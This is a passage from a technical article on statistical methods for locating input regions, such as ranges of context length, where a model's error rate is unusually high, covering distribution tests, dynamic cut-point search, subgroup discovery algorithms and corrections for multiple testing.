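| Steady rise from 0% to 40% | 66.7 | 45.8 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 6.7% up to 50, 33.3% above | 66.7 | 45.8 | 0.75 | 0.42 |

The test needs no bins, and we can also use the gap to find where a region begins and ends. The support difference of any interval is the gap at its upper end minus the gap at its lower end. For the interval from 40 to 60, this is 25 − (−25), or 50 points, the same value as before. The interval with the largest support difference therefore runs between the points where the gap is lowest and highest. Kuiper's test, a variant of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, uses the difference between the gap's values at these two points as its statistic.

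The gap rises wherever the local error rate is above the overall rate, and falls wherever it is below. Its turning points therefore mark where the model becomes worse or better than average. In the example with a steadily rising error rate, the gap turns at 50 thousand tokens, where the error rate passes the overall rate of 20%. The model's behaviour does not change abruptly at that length, and an analyst who can tolerate an error rate of 30% would want a different boundary.

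The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can also miss small regions. Suppose the model fails on all 20 questions in a narrow range in the middle, while its other 180 errors are spread evenly over the remaining 980 questions. D is then only 0.05, with a p-value of about 0.8. If an analyst had chosen that range in advance, 20 failures out of 20 would be overwhelming evidence of a weakness.

### Curves of the error rate

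Another way to avoid bins is to estimate the error rate at every length and draw it as a curve. A simple method moves a window along the range of lengths and calculates the error rate among the questions inside it. More refined methods give nearby questions more weight than distant ones, or fit a flexible curve to all the outcomes at once.

The analyst can turn the curve into a region by choosing the highest tolerable error rate. With the steady rise, a limit of 30% gives the region "length is above 75", and a limit of 20% gives "length is above 50". The boundary depends on how much risk the analyst accepts, not on which cut best separates failures from successes. Unlike d, the curve also shows whether the error rate rises gradually or jumps.

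The width of the window matters in much the same way as the width of a bin. With a window 20 thousand tokens wide, the curve in the main example reaches the correct peak of 60% at a length of 50 thousand, but the sudden changes at 40 thousand and 60 thousand become slopes. A limit of 20% would then give a region from 34 to 66 thousand, and a limit of 50% would give one from 46 to 54 thousand. With a window 60 thousand tokens wide, the peak is only 26.7%, so a limit of 30% would give no region. A narrower window follows the true rate more closely, but it contains fewer questions, so its estimate is less certain.

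The curve must also be able to change direction. Ordinary logistic regression assumes that the error rate only rises or only falls with length. On the main example, it would fit a flat line at 20% and miss the region, as CCSM does.

Curves work less well for several features at once, because the number of nearby cases falls quickly as features are added. If the features are unrelated and spread evenly, a window covering a fifth of one feature's range contains about 200 of the 1,000 questions, while a window covering a fifth of the range of each of three features contains about 8. If the true error rate is 20%, the estimate from 8 questions has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, compared with about 3 points for the estimate from 200.

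### Testing combinations by rank

Sugiyama and Borgwardt (2017), in *Finding Statistically Significant Interactions between Continuous Features*, define precisely what a combination of continuous features means, which CCSM leaves open. They describe their method, C-Tarone, as the first to find all significant combinations of continuous features while controlling false positives. This claim predates the similar one for CCSM.

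C-Tarone replaces each value with its rank, scaled so that the lowest value in the data becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then multiplies the ranks of the features in the combination. A question with a rank of 0.9 on length and 0.8 on difficulty scores 0.72, while one with ranks of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.09. The score is high only if every feature is high, so it is a gradual version of "long and difficult". To look for questions that are long and easy, an analyst would have to add a reversed copy of the difficulty feature.

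The method then tests whether the average score differs between the two groups. It uses a G-test, which is closely related to the chi-square test:

G = 2N × sum over all cells of O × ln(O / E)

O and E are the observed and expected shares of all cases in each cell of a two-by-two table. Each case adds its score to the "high" column and 1 minus its score to the other.

The correction for multiple tests uses an idea from the statistician Robert Tarone. A combination's overall average score limits how small its p-value can be. If even that minimum would not be significant, the combination can't produce a false positive, so the correction doesn't have to count it. Adding a feature never raises the average score, so the search can skip whole branches, much as STUCCO does. Sugiyama and Borgwardt prove that this method keeps the probability of any false positive below the chosen level.

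Like CCSM, C-Tarone fails on the main example when applied to length alone, because failures and successes both have an average rank of 0.5. With the steady rise, G is 28 and the p-value is about 1 in 10 million. The test is cautious in this case, because scores spread between 0 and 1 vary less than the yes-or-no values the G-test was designed for.

A combination can be significant even if some of its features don't matter. Suppose the error rate rises steadily with length, and a second feature is unrelated to both length and errors. The average score for the two together is still higher among failures, because failures are longer on average. G is 8.8, with a p-value of 0.003, so the method could report the combination even though only length matters. As with CCSM, the output names features but doesn't give ranges.

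Sugiyama and Borgwardt compared C-Tarone with a search that first split every feature at its median. On artificial data and ten real data sets, a larger share of C-Tarone's results than of the other search's matched combinations that a decision tree had used. On the artificial data, C-Tarone's share was several orders of magnitude larger, but both shares were close to zero because only exact matches counted. The artificial data also suited C-Tarone, since the relevant features rose and fell together in only one of the two groups. The product of ranks can detect this pattern, but a median split may miss it.

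They also tried to search every possible interval, which would have produced actual ranges. With 100 cases and 10 features, there are 49,500 intervals before any are combined. The program had not finished after 48 hours, so they left this approach out of the comparison.

### Use on model errors

No published work appears to apply CCSM to a model's errors. The closest work from the same group is *Explaining Mispredictions of Machine Learning Models using Rule Induction* (Cito, Dillig and colleagues, 2021), which shares two authors with the CCSM paper. It evaluates its method on models that Facebook used for software engineering. The method builds rules from conditions that compare a feature with a particular value, so it relies on cut points.

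Later work on the same problem has continued in this direction. In the master's thesis *Explaining Mispredictions of Machine Learning Models with Influential Input Features*, Buchwinkler mentions CCSM as related work but builds rules with decision trees and other search methods. In *Efficient Understanding of Machine Learning Model Mispredictions*, Eberlein, Cito and Grunske also use decision trees. One of their examples is a model that predicts whether two sets of changes to a program will conflict. The earlier method by Cito and colleagues found that this model tends to be wrong when developers have changed the same files in parallel and removed more than two files.

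An analyst could still use CCSM to screen many features before looking for ranges. It would suit counts where higher values are plausibly worse, such as how often an AI agent repeats a particular pair of actions, since an action log has much the same form as a navigation log. For features such as length, where failures may be most common at middle values, a distribution test is a safer first check.

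Eberlein and colleagues report that engineers at Facebook learned from the rules that long crash traces were a major source of one model's errors. The engineers gave the model more features, which reduced its errors. They might have made the same discovery by comparing average trace lengths, but that comparison could not have given them a cutoff for deciding which new traces were long.

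## Choosing cut points during the search

Fixed bins can hide a failure region whose edges fall inside them. A search can avoid this by using *dynamic cut points*, which it chooses from the cases it is considering at the time. The main obstacle is the number of possible combinations.

### How many boxes there are

A finite data set can be divided by a cut point in only a limited number of ways. If one question has 39,900 tokens and the next longer one has 40,100, every cut point between them gives the same split. With 1,000 different lengths, an interval can start at any length and end at the same one or any longer one, which gives 1,000 × 1,001 / 2 = 500,500 non-empty intervals. A computer can check them all quickly.

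Intervals on several features together define a *box*. Five features with 1,000 different values each allow up to 500,500⁵ boxes, or about 3 × 10²⁸. A computer that checked a billion boxes a second would need about a trillion years to check them all.

Many of these boxes can't be the best one. If we move each side of a box inward until it reaches a failure, we remove only successes, so the support difference can't fall. So at least one best box has a failure on every side. With 200 failures, this leaves 20,100 intervals per feature and about 3 × 10²¹ boxes, which is still far too many to check.

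An exact search has to rule out many boxes at once. *Towards Efficient Discriminative Pattern Mining in Hybrid Domains* (Kameya, 2019) does this by calculating the highest score that any narrower version of a pattern could reach. As with STUCCO's chi-square bound, the extreme case is a narrower box that keeps every failure and no successes, so no box inside another can have a support difference greater than the outer box's support among failures. Once the search has found the range from 40 to 60, with a difference of 50 points, it can skip every box that contains fewer than 100 of the 200 failures, along with all the boxes inside it.

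In a test on measurements of iris flowers, Kameya's algorithm found a pattern that fitted 94% of one species and no flowers of the other two. The pattern had lower and upper limits on both petal length and petal width, so it described a region in the middle of both ranges. However, the algorithm selects its possible cut points before the search, so it can only find the best pattern those cut points allow.

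MergeSD, the exact algorithm of Grosskreutz and Rüping, uses bounds that link related ranges of the same feature. For example, any subgroup of questions with up to 40 thousand tokens can be split at 20 thousand, and its support difference is the sum of the differences for the two parts. If no subgroup in the lower range exceeds 8 points and none in the upper range exceeds 9, no subgroup in the combined range can exceed 17. The search can skip all subgroups in the combined range if it already has a result with 50 points.

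Grosskreutz and Rüping report that their algorithm greatly speeds up the search when a feature has more than a few possible cut points. But according to Meeng and Knobbe, the algorithm needs a very large data structure and separate runs for categorical and numeric descriptions.

A general-purpose solver can also choose the cut points. In *Using Constraints to Discover Sparse and Alternative Subgroup Descriptions*, Bach (2024) uses a solver to choose a lower and an upper limit for every feature so that weighted relative accuracy is as high as possible. A case belongs to the resulting box if all its values lie within the limits. Using a solver lets an analyst add requirements, such as a maximum number of features, without designing a new algorithm.

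The problem is hard because of the number of features. If that number is fixed, the number of boxes grows only polynomially with the number of cases. Bach proved that finding the best box is NP-hard when the description may use only a limited number of the available features, so no known method solves every such problem in polynomial time.

The special case of a box that contains all the failures and no successes is easy to check. We take the lowest and highest value of each feature among the failures and see whether any success lies within those limits. This rarely helps with model errors, because a few scattered failures can stretch the box over most of the data. In the 1,000-question example, the box would cover almost the entire range of lengths.

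### Cutting again inside each subgroup

Most methods give up the guarantee of finding the best box. A simple one calculates new cut points each time the search adds a condition, using only the cases in the current subgroup. Suppose a program divides the questions in each subgroup into four equal-frequency bins by length and tries every cut point as a one-sided condition, such as "length is above 25". In the full data, the cut points are 25, 50 and 75. If the program always keeps the condition with the largest support difference, it proceeds as follows:

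| Condition added | Questions left | Error rate | Support difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length above 25 | 750 | 23% | 15.6 points |
| Length at most 62.5 | 375 | 37% | 39.1 points |
| Length above 34.4 | 281 | 46% | 44.9 points |

No fourth cut raises the support difference. The resulting range, 34.4 to 62.5, is much closer than four fixed bins can get, though not exact. Even if the search could merge those bins, its best range would be 25 to 75, with an error rate of 30% and a support difference of 31 points.

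Cutting again also helps when the right cut point depends on another feature. In the earlier example, where the model struggles with long legal texts and with short texts on other topics, no cut on length separates failures from successes in the full data. Within "topic is law", a cut at 50 separates texts with a 4% error rate from texts with a 36% error rate. But the search reaches this cut only if it keeps "topic is law" as a candidate, even though its support difference is zero. Meeng and Knobbe point out that most algorithms share this weakness, because they choose thresholds one at a time without considering how the features vary together.

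Khade, Lin and Patel developed a supervised adaptive discretisation for contrast patterns in data with both categorical and continuous features. It is supervised because it uses the group labels to choose cut points, and adaptive because the intervals vary between patterns. If the labels are "failure" and "success", the patterns describe model errors.

### Peeling off the edges

The statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher introduced a more gradual approach, which they called bump hunting. Their Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM) starts with a box that contains all the data and repeatedly peels a thin slice off one side. Bach sets out a version with these steps:

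1. For each feature, try removing a fixed fraction of the remaining cases from the low end, and then the same fraction from the high end.
2. Keep the smaller box with the best score, even if the score has fallen.
3. Repeat until the box reaches a minimum size.
4. Return the best box found along the way.

We can apply this to the 1,000 questions, with a peeling fraction of 10% and the support difference as the score. The first peel removes either the shortest 100 questions or the longest 100, which tie on score. If the program breaks ties by removing the shortest questions, the second peel removes 90 more of them, leaving a range of 19 to 100. After four peels, the lower limit is 34.4. Another peel from that end would cut into the failure region, so the program starts removing the longest questions instead.

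After 15 peels, the range runs from 39.7 to 60.3 and contains 206 questions, and the model fails on 59% of them. The next peel removes about 21 questions, most of them from inside the region, and lowers the support difference. The program continues peeling to the minimum size but returns the range from 39.7 to 60.3.

Small peels matter because an early mistake is hard to correct. With a peeling fraction of 50%, the first cut would fall at 50 and remove half of the failure region. Friedman and Fisher's full method can enlarge the box again in a second phase, called pasting, but Bach notes that many implementations omit pasting because it often has little effect. Peeling produces one box at a time, so to find a second failure region, the analyst has to run it again on the cases outside the first box.

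### Finding the best interval in one pass

For a single feature, an algorithm can find the exact best interval without checking all 500,500. BestInterval, which Mampaey and colleagues introduced in 2012, chooses both ends of the interval together. When the score is the support difference, its logic is to sort the questions by length and keep a running total, adding 0.5 points for each failure (one of 200) and subtracting 0.125 points for each success (one of 800).

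This total is the gap that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses. It is lowest at 40 thousand tokens and highest at 60 thousand, and the largest rise is the 50 points between them. The program can find the failure region in one pass, storing only the lowest total so far and the largest rise from it. With real data, the edges may be off by a few questions because failures are not evenly spaced.

Meeng and Knobbe explain that the one-pass method requires a score with certain mathematical properties, which weighted relative accuracy has. A score based on the error rate alone would be useful only with a minimum size, because an interval that contains only a single failed question has an error rate of 100%.

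Choosing both ends together matters most for regions in the middle of a range. The best one-sided conditions in the example are "length is above 40" and "length is at most 60", and each has a support difference of only 25 points. If a region lies exactly in the middle and the error rate is constant elsewhere, the best one-sided condition has half the support difference of the region. A search that uses one-sided conditions must keep one of these weaker conditions and add the opposite limit later. If it discards conditions with a support difference below 30 points, it misses the region. If its only cut point is 50, the support difference is zero, so the search finds no condition to refine.

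Using BestInterval on one feature after another doesn't guarantee the best box. The best interval for length may change once the search adds a condition on difficulty, and the best pair of intervals may include one that looks ordinary on its own.

### Bins chosen for their scores

BestInterval returns one interval per feature. FLEXI, the method in *Flexibly Mining Better Subgroups* (Nguyen and Vreeken, 2015), instead divides a feature's whole range into bins and chooses the division with the highest average score per bin. It starts from 20 equal-frequency bins and considers every way of merging neighbouring bins. When the search adds a condition, FLEXI repeats this on the cases in the new subgroup.

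It does not have to list every division, because the best division into k bins contains a best division into k − 1 bins:

best(k, i) = maximum over j < i of [best(k − 1, j) + score(bins j + 1 to i merged)]

Here best(k, i) is the highest total score from merging the first i starting bins into k bins. The program uses dynamic programming to calculate these values in order, then divides each total for the full range by its number of bins and picks the highest average. With 20 starting bins, this takes a few thousand steps, whereas an exhaustive search would have to score all 524,288 possible divisions.

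In the example, each starting bin covers 5 thousand tokens, so 40 and 60 are both available as cut points. With the size of the support difference as the score, ignoring its sign, the main candidates compare as follows:

| Cut points | Scores of the bins | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 25, 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 40, 60 | 25, 50, 25 | 100 | 33.3 |
| 40, 50, 60 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 100 | 25 |

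The division with cut points at 40 and 60 has the highest average. Splitting the failure region in half would give the same sum, which helps explain why Nguyen and Vreeken got better results by maximising the average. If the region ran from 42 to 58, the starting bins would prevent FLEXI from finding the exact edges.

The published formula for weighted relative accuracy keeps the sign, so the extra errors in some bins cancel out the missing errors in others, and every division of the full data has an average score of exactly zero. An analyst who uses this score should therefore take absolute values. Another score that Nguyen and Vreeken use, the Kullback–Leibler divergence weighted by subgroup size, avoids this problem because it is never negative. It also selects 40 and 60 in this example.

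Nguyen and Vreeken compared FLEXI with several other ways of creating intervals on 12 data sets, and gave detailed results for the six largest. FLEXI had the highest average weighted relative accuracy over the 50 best subgroups on all six. Equal-frequency bins reached 27% to 88% of FLEXI's score, and a best-interval method by Mampaey and colleagues reached 33% to 88%. The best-interval method supplies only one interval per feature at each step, so averaging over 50 subgroups puts it at a disadvantage. These results don't show that FLEXI finds a better single subgroup.

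### What comparisons of the strategies found

Meeng and Knobbe carried out the broadest comparison, with 17,020 experiments. They describe each strategy by four choices:

- *Timing:* the program chooses cut points separately for each subgroup, or once before the search.
- *Type of condition:* it uses one-sided conditions, such as "length is above 40", or separate named bins.
- *Granularity:* it tries every value as a cut point, or only a few values that divide the cases into bins of equal frequency.
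- *Selection:* it keeps all acceptable conditions on a feature, or only the best one.

These choices allow 16 combinations. Meeng and Knobbe tested the nine they considered useful, and added BestInterval for two-class outcomes. They used six data sets with two-class outcomes and seven with numeric outcomes, including census records, medical data and a forest-cover data set with 581,012 cases. Most experiments used a beam search, which carried the 100 best subgroups from each level to the next, up to four conditions deep.

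The results for two-class outcomes are the most relevant to model errors, because failure and success are two classes. The next table compares the best subgroup that each option found, with weighted relative accuracy as the score:

| Options compared | First option better | Second option better |
|---|---|---|
| Cut points for each subgroup, or once before the search | 19 of 72 | 28 of 72 |
| One-sided conditions, or named bins | 65 of 72 | 2 of 72 |
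| Every value, or a few cut points | 38 of 48 | 4 of 48 |
| All conditions kept, or only the best | 30 of 96 | few; most were ties |

The clearest result is that one-sided conditions outperformed named bins. On two of the data sets, strategies with named bins scored at least 35% lower than BestInterval. When the score was weighted relative accuracy, named bins usually worked best with only two bins per feature. Two bins would completely hide the failure region in the 1,000-question example.

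Strategies that tried every value won more often, but those that tried only a few cut points still reached about 97% of their score. Keeping only the best condition on each feature also made little difference, with scores differing by more than 5% in only 5 of the 96 comparisons.

Meeng and Knobbe conclude that it is often best to choose cut points during the search, in a fine-grained way, with one-sided conditions and several candidates per feature. The table doesn't support choosing cut points during the search for two-class outcomes, although doing so did clearly better with two other scores that give less weight to subgroup size. It also did better in 19 of 28 comparisons on numeric outcomes when the program used one-sided conditions, tried a few cut points and kept all candidates. An analyst ranking failure regions by support difference should therefore expect less benefit from choosing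 cut points during the search than the general conclusion suggests.

No other strategy beat BestInterval when descriptions had only one condition. When descriptions were longer, only the two most demanding strategies matched or beat it on three of the six data sets. Meeng and Knobbe recommend BestInterval for finding high-scoring subgroups when the outcome has two classes.

These experiments provide little evidence about small failure regions, because every subgroup had to contain at least 10% of the cases. The ten questions about drug doses, with their 90% error rate, would have been far too few to form a subgroup. The strategies with the highest scores also tended to return many versions of the same subgroup. An analyst might get ten results that all describe the range from 40 to 60 with slightly different edges, and miss a separate weakness.

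Searching more thoroughly brought little improvement. When Meeng and Knobbe removed beam search's limit of 100 subgroups per level, only seven of the best subgroups for two-class outcomes changed, and their scores changed by less than 0.7% on average. The longest search without the limit took more than seven days, while the longest beam search took 67 seconds.

Bach compared the solver with faster methods, including PRIM and BestInterval, on 27 data sets and reached a similar conclusion. The faster methods found subgroups of similar quality in between a tenth and a hundredth of the time. Their subgroups were sometimes better on new data, because the solver fitted chance patterns in the original cases more closely. Limiting the number of features reduced this overfitting, and descriptions with only a few features were still relatively good.

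Bach also used both kinds of search to find alternative descriptions, which cover nearly the same cases with different features. These could help when length only appears to cause errors. In the earlier example, "topic is law" covers 175 of the 200 questions in the length range, so it might appear as an alternative. The analyst would then know to compare the effects of topic and length.

### When the best subgroup is not a box

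All the methods so far look for a single box, but the best subgroup of a given minimum size may have another shape. Yang and colleagues proved that if the data divide into uniform regions, within which all cases have the same outcome probabilities, a best subgroup consists of whole regions plus part of at most one other. The 1,000-question example divides into such regions.

They measure how unusual a subgroup is by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, this time without weighting it by size. If a subgroup has error rate r and the overall error rate is p, the divergence is

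KL = r log₂(r / p) + (1 − r) log₂((1 − r) / (1 − p))

The divergence is zero when r equals p, and it grows as r moves away from p in either direction. The proof relies on this curve bending upwards. Suppose a subgroup contains part of region A and part of region B. We can exchange cases from A for cases from B without changing the subgroup's size. As we do, r changes at a steady rate, so the divergence is highest at one end of the exchange, where at least one region is completely included or excluded. Repeating the argument leaves at most one partial region.

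Suppose an analyst wants a subgroup of at least 300 questions. The best choice is the whole failure region of 200 questions plus 100 others, which together contain 130 errors, an error rate of 43%. The 100 others can have any length outside the region, so the ranges from 30 to 60 and from 40 to 70 are equally good. If very long inputs formed a second failure region, the best subgroup might join two separate ranges with "or", which no single box can describe.

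The theorem also assumes that we can take any fraction of a region and that we know the true probabilities. Real data fit these conditions only approximately. If the error rate rises steadily with length, for example, no region is uniform. Yang and colleagues leave open how far the result holds when the assumptions fail.

AtomSD has two steps. First, a decision tree divides the data into regions within which outcomes are similar, using a criterion that balances fit against simplicity. The second step starts with all regions selected and repeatedly adds or removes whichever one most increases the divergence, as long as the subgroup stays above the minimum size. It then tries trimming a single region, and alternates between the two kinds of change until neither helps.

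This step takes the best immediate improvement because finding the best set of whole regions is NP-hard. Yang and colleagues prove this by showing that a general solution would also solve the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a target.

In the 1,000-question example, taking the best immediate improvement leads to the wrong result. Suppose the tree has correctly found the ranges up to 40, from 40 to 60, and above 60. Removing either the lowest or the highest range gives a divergence of 0.019. Removing the middle range, where the model fails, gives 0.053, so the program removes that range first. This leaves the 800 questions on which the model is reliable, and no single addition, removal or trim brings the program back to the failure region. The best subgroup of at least 300 questions has a divergence of 0.201.

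An analyst looking for failures can avoid this by maximising the error rate instead. The program then removes one of the outer ranges and trims the other to 100 questions, which gives the subgroup with a 43% error rate. Once the program has found the regions, which is the hard part, selecting among them is easy if the outcome is pass-or-fail and the program is allowed to take part of a region. It can add regions from the highest error rate to the lowest, and take only as much of the last one as it needs.

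Yang and colleagues tested AtomSD on 19 data sets, with minimum subgroup sizes from 50 to 300 cases, and measured the divergence on cases kept out of the search. Its average rank among five methods was 1.25. The four other methods ran with their default settings and had no way to target a particular minimum size. They scored zero when they returned no subgroup that was large enough. Part of AtomSD's lead therefore comes from a task the others were not designed for. Without the requirement to meet a series of minimum sizes, AtomSD had the best result on 10 of the 19 data sets.

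AtomSD found no subgroup in a data set on forest fires. A method based on neural networks did better than AtomSD at every minimum size on a data set about aircraft control. All 19 data sets had continuous outcomes, so the tests don't measure how well AtomSD finds failure regions when each answer is either right or wrong. They are closer to an evaluation that gives each answer a graded score.

AtomSD can also improve a subgroup that another method has found. It takes the uniform regions that overlap the subgroup and repeats the selection among them. In the tests, this usually increased the divergence on held-out cases, whichever of the four other methods had produced the subgroup.

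## Telling a real failure region from a chance one

A search that tries many subgroups and cut points will find some subgroups with high error rates even if the model's errors follow no pattern. Before acting on a result, an analyst needs to know how high the worst subgroup's error rate would be by chance.

### Why the worst subgroup looks worse than it is

Suppose a model fails on 20% of questions whatever their features, and an analyst compares 100 unrelated subgroups of 25 questions each. An error rate measured on 25 questions has a standard error of 8 percentage points, so the worst of the 100 subgroups will typically have an error rate of about 40%. On new questions from that subgroup, the error rate would fall back to about 20%.

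Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (León and Anderson, 2026) explains, for clinical trials, that choosing a subgroup for its extreme estimate biases that estimate towards extremes. An ordinary confidence interval then misses the true value too often. Comparisons of groups that nobody searched for can also mislead. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common summaries of performance gaps between groups exaggerate the gaps because they don't account for sampling noise.

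Repantis and colleagues saw a sharp drop of this kind in an audit of LongBench v2, a benchmark of questions about long documents. In one half of their data, the error rate was 36 points lower on inputs with many names and similar phrases than on the rest, but in the other half it was only 5 points lower. The first figure was probably much too large, though the true difference may not be zero.

Choosing cut points freely makes the problem worse. Suppose length has no effect on errors in a set of 1,000 questions with 200 failures. If the analyst fixes the range from 40 to 60 thousand tokens in advance, the median support difference across samples, ignoring sign, is about 2 points. If the analyst searches every interval and takes the largest difference, the median is 9.5 points.

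*A Model-free Approach for Testing Association* (2020) found that even a search for one cut point can raise the chance of at least one false finding to 30% if it tests every candidate with an ordinary chi-square test at the 5% level.

### Bonferroni over every interval

With 500,500 intervals, a Bonferroni correction at 5% requires a p-value below 0.05 / 500,500, or about 1 in 10 million, which corresponds to a chi-square above about 28. The failure region in the main example has a chi-square of 250, so it passes easily.

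In a weaker region, between 40 and 60 thousand tokens, the model fails on 64 of 200 questions (32%), compared with 136 of the other 800 (17%). The chi-square is 22.5, and the p-value is about 2 in a million. That would be strong evidence if the analyst had chosen the range in advance, but multiplying the p-value by the 500,500 possible ranges gives a number above 1. A region of this size would need at least 67 errors to pass the correction.

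Bonferroni is too strict here because the intervals overlap. The range from 40 to 60 and the same range with one extra question share 200 of their 201 questions, so a chance cluster of errors that makes one look bad will almost always make the other look bad. Bonferroni adds the two risks of a false alarm as if both false alarms could never happen together. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (2017) lists this kind of positive association between tests as one of the conditions where Bonferroni loses the most power.

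One remedy is to test fewer intervals. Ten equal bins form 55 runs of one or more adjacent bins, which relaxes the required p-value to about 0.0009, and the weaker region passes. *Calibrating the scan statistic* (2020) found that a thinned-out set of intervals had about the same power as the full set, or slightly more. Its successor, *Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values* (2021), says the set must contain enough intervals to approximate any interval, but few enough to keep the correction small.

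### Shuffling the errors

A permutation test can account for the overlap without thinning the intervals. It measures how extreme the best result becomes when the features have no connection to the errors:

1. Keep every question's features, but shuffle the marks "failed" and "succeeded" among the questions.
2. Repeat the whole search, including the choice of cut points, and record only the highest score.
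3. Do this many times, for example 999.
4. Compare the original score with the recorded ones.

The adjusted p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a highest score at least as large as the original) / (1 + number of shuffles)

*PERMUTOOLS* (2024), which describes a software package for such tests, calls this max correction. Each shuffle contributes a single number, so near-identical intervals no longer count as separate risks of a false positive.

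For a search that ranks intervals by support difference, Kuiper's test gives approximately the same answer without shuffling, because its statistic is the largest support difference of any interval, ignoring sign. With 200 failures and 800 successes, the statistic exceeds 13.6 points by chance 5% of the time. The weaker region has a difference of 15 points and an adjusted p-value of about 0.02, so it passes. A region of 200 questions now needs 62 errors to pass, instead of 67.

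The score determines which regions the test can detect. Suppose the model fails on all 20 questions in a narrow range. The range's support difference is only 10 points, below the 13.6 required, but its chi-square is 82, so shuffling with chi-square as the score would detect it. With the error rate as the score and no minimum size, no region could be significant, because every shuffle contains an interval with an error rate of 100%.

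After each shuffle of the errors, the analyst has to repeat the whole search, including recalculating any bins that depend on the errors, such as entropy-based bins. Testing only the interval that scored best on the original data would not account for all the other intervals the search tried.

The test also assumes that the marks are exchangeable, meaning that every assignment of marks to questions would be equally likely if the features had no effect. This fails if, for example, ten questions concern the same document and the model misreads it. Those errors occur together, so shuffling the marks individually makes chance clusters look rarer than they are.

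There is good evidence that the permutation method works. According to *BOSS* (2023), Hilsenbeck and Clark used simulations to compare several corrections for searching over cut points, and permutation came closest to the results on an independent validation sample. Arias-Castro, Castro and colleagues proved in *Distribution-Free Detection of Structured Anomalies* (2015) that in large samples, scanning all intervals and calibrating by permutation is as powerful as a test based on the known distribution of anomaly-free data. Their result covers pass-or-fail data.

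If failures are rare, many shuffles produce the same highest score, and these ties reduce the test's power. *Power improvements and exact shortcuts for closed permutation maxT testing* (Corradini, Wright and colleagues, 2026) presents two ways of handling ties that detected more real effects in simulations with sparse outcomes, while still controlling false positives.

Shuffling can take a long time when the search covers many features. The longest beam search in Meeng and Knobbe's comparison took 67 seconds, so 999 repetitions would take almost 19 hours on one machine. For a single feature, a formula can replace the shuffles. Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, uses one that evaluates all cut points together. Applied to pass-or-fail marks, it sorts the questions by length and calculates

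W(i) = (errors among the i shortest inputs − i × overall error rate) / (σ√n)

where n is the number of questions and σ is the standard deviation of the marks, here 0.4. The feature is significant at the 5% level if W goes above 1.358 or below −1.358 at any point. In the main example, W is −3.16 at 40 thousand tokens and 3.16 at 60 thousand. FairTree splits the data where W is furthest from zero and repeats the test in each part, so it can find the second edge later.

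In Debelak's simulations, this test had more power than a permutation variant, and both had satisfactory false-positive rates. But it is less suited to detecting weak regions in the middle of a range. For the weaker region above, W only ranges from −0.95 to 0.95, so the test doesn't detect the region. Kuiper's test does, because it measures the full rise of 1.90 between those values rather than the distance of either from zero.

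### Limiting the share of false findings

Bonferroni and max correction limit the chance of even one false finding. An analyst who plans to investigate every result may accept a few false ones if most are real. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of findings that are false, counted as zero when there are no findings.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls this rate. It sorts the L p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most q × r / L, and accepts the first r results. Suppose an analyst tests 20 subgroups with q at 10%, and the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.030, with all others above 0.10. Their limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so the procedure accepts four subgroups. Bonferroni at 10% would accept two. The procedure is guaranteed to control the rate only if the tests are independent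 or have certain kinds of positive dependence.

When a search chooses its own cut points, it can report the same range many times with slightly different limits, which makes the number of findings misleading. If it reports 90 near-copies of the range from 40 to 60 thousand tokens, a 10% limit on the share of false findings allows about 10 false ones elsewhere. An analyst should therefore reduce the near-copies to one range before applying the limit, and test that range on different data.

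Slice Finder uses another method, *alpha-investing*, because the number of slices to be tested isn't known in advance. The search starts with a budget of α, uses some of it on each test, and gains more whenever a test is significant. This controls the expected number of false findings divided by the expected number of all findings, a close relative of the false discovery rate. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* describes a policy called "Best-foot-forward", which invests the whole budget in every test. The policy relies on real problems coming early, which is plausible because Slice Finder tests simple, large slices first. If the policy is followed literally, however, one non-significant test uses up the budget, and a small but severe weakness further down the list can't be detected.

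Slice Finder also tests only the slices whose effect size passes a threshold, and it doesn't count the slices it drops as tests. It calculates the effect size from the same errors as the test, so it has already selected slices that look bad by chance. The *Tutorial* warns that such a filter can break the guarantee unless the filter and the test are independent when there is no real effect. Azevedo made a similar objection to STUCCO's correction.

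False findings can be very common when a language model proposes the patterns. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) used generative models to look for patterns in other models' behaviour, such as dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. When the searching model also classified which patterns counted as findings, the estimated false discovery rate was between 40% and 95%.

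To reduce it, Madras and colleagues spent half of the queries on the search and the other half on testing the proposed patterns with new inputs. They converted each p-value into an e-value, which resembles the money a gambler would have after starting with $1 and betting against the assumption of no effect. If the assumption is true, the average is at most $1. Sorting K e-values from largest to smallest, the procedure accepts the top k, for the largest k that satisfies

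k × (k-th largest e-value) / K ≥ 1 / α

This works however much the patterns overlap, but it requires strong evidence. With 20 patterns and α at 10%, a single finding needs an e-value of 200, which is a p-value of about 6 in a million under one standard conversion, e = 0.5 / √p. Madras and colleagues used a more powerful version and still found 36% fewer true patterns on average than without the control. Their method, DISCO, recovers some of this loss by correcting for the number of patterns it tested rather than a maximum set beforehand. At a target of 10%, it found more true patterns than the other methods with the same guarantee.

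### Checking on cases the search did not use

A holdout set offers a simpler protection. The analyst splits the cases at random, searches one part freely, and tests only a few candidate regions on the other. The correction for multiple testing then has to cover only those few candidates, not the whole search.

Suppose the analyst splits the 1,000 questions in half, searches one half, and finds the weaker region among the five best candidates, whether or not it is significant there. If the holdout half matches the overall proportions, the model fails on 32 of the 100 questions in the region and 68 of the other 400. This gives a chi-square of 11.25 and a p-value of about 0.0008. The threshold for five tests is 0.01, so the region passes, although it failed the Bonferroni correction over all intervals on twice as much data. Allowing for random variation in the holdout half, it would pass about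 75% of the time.

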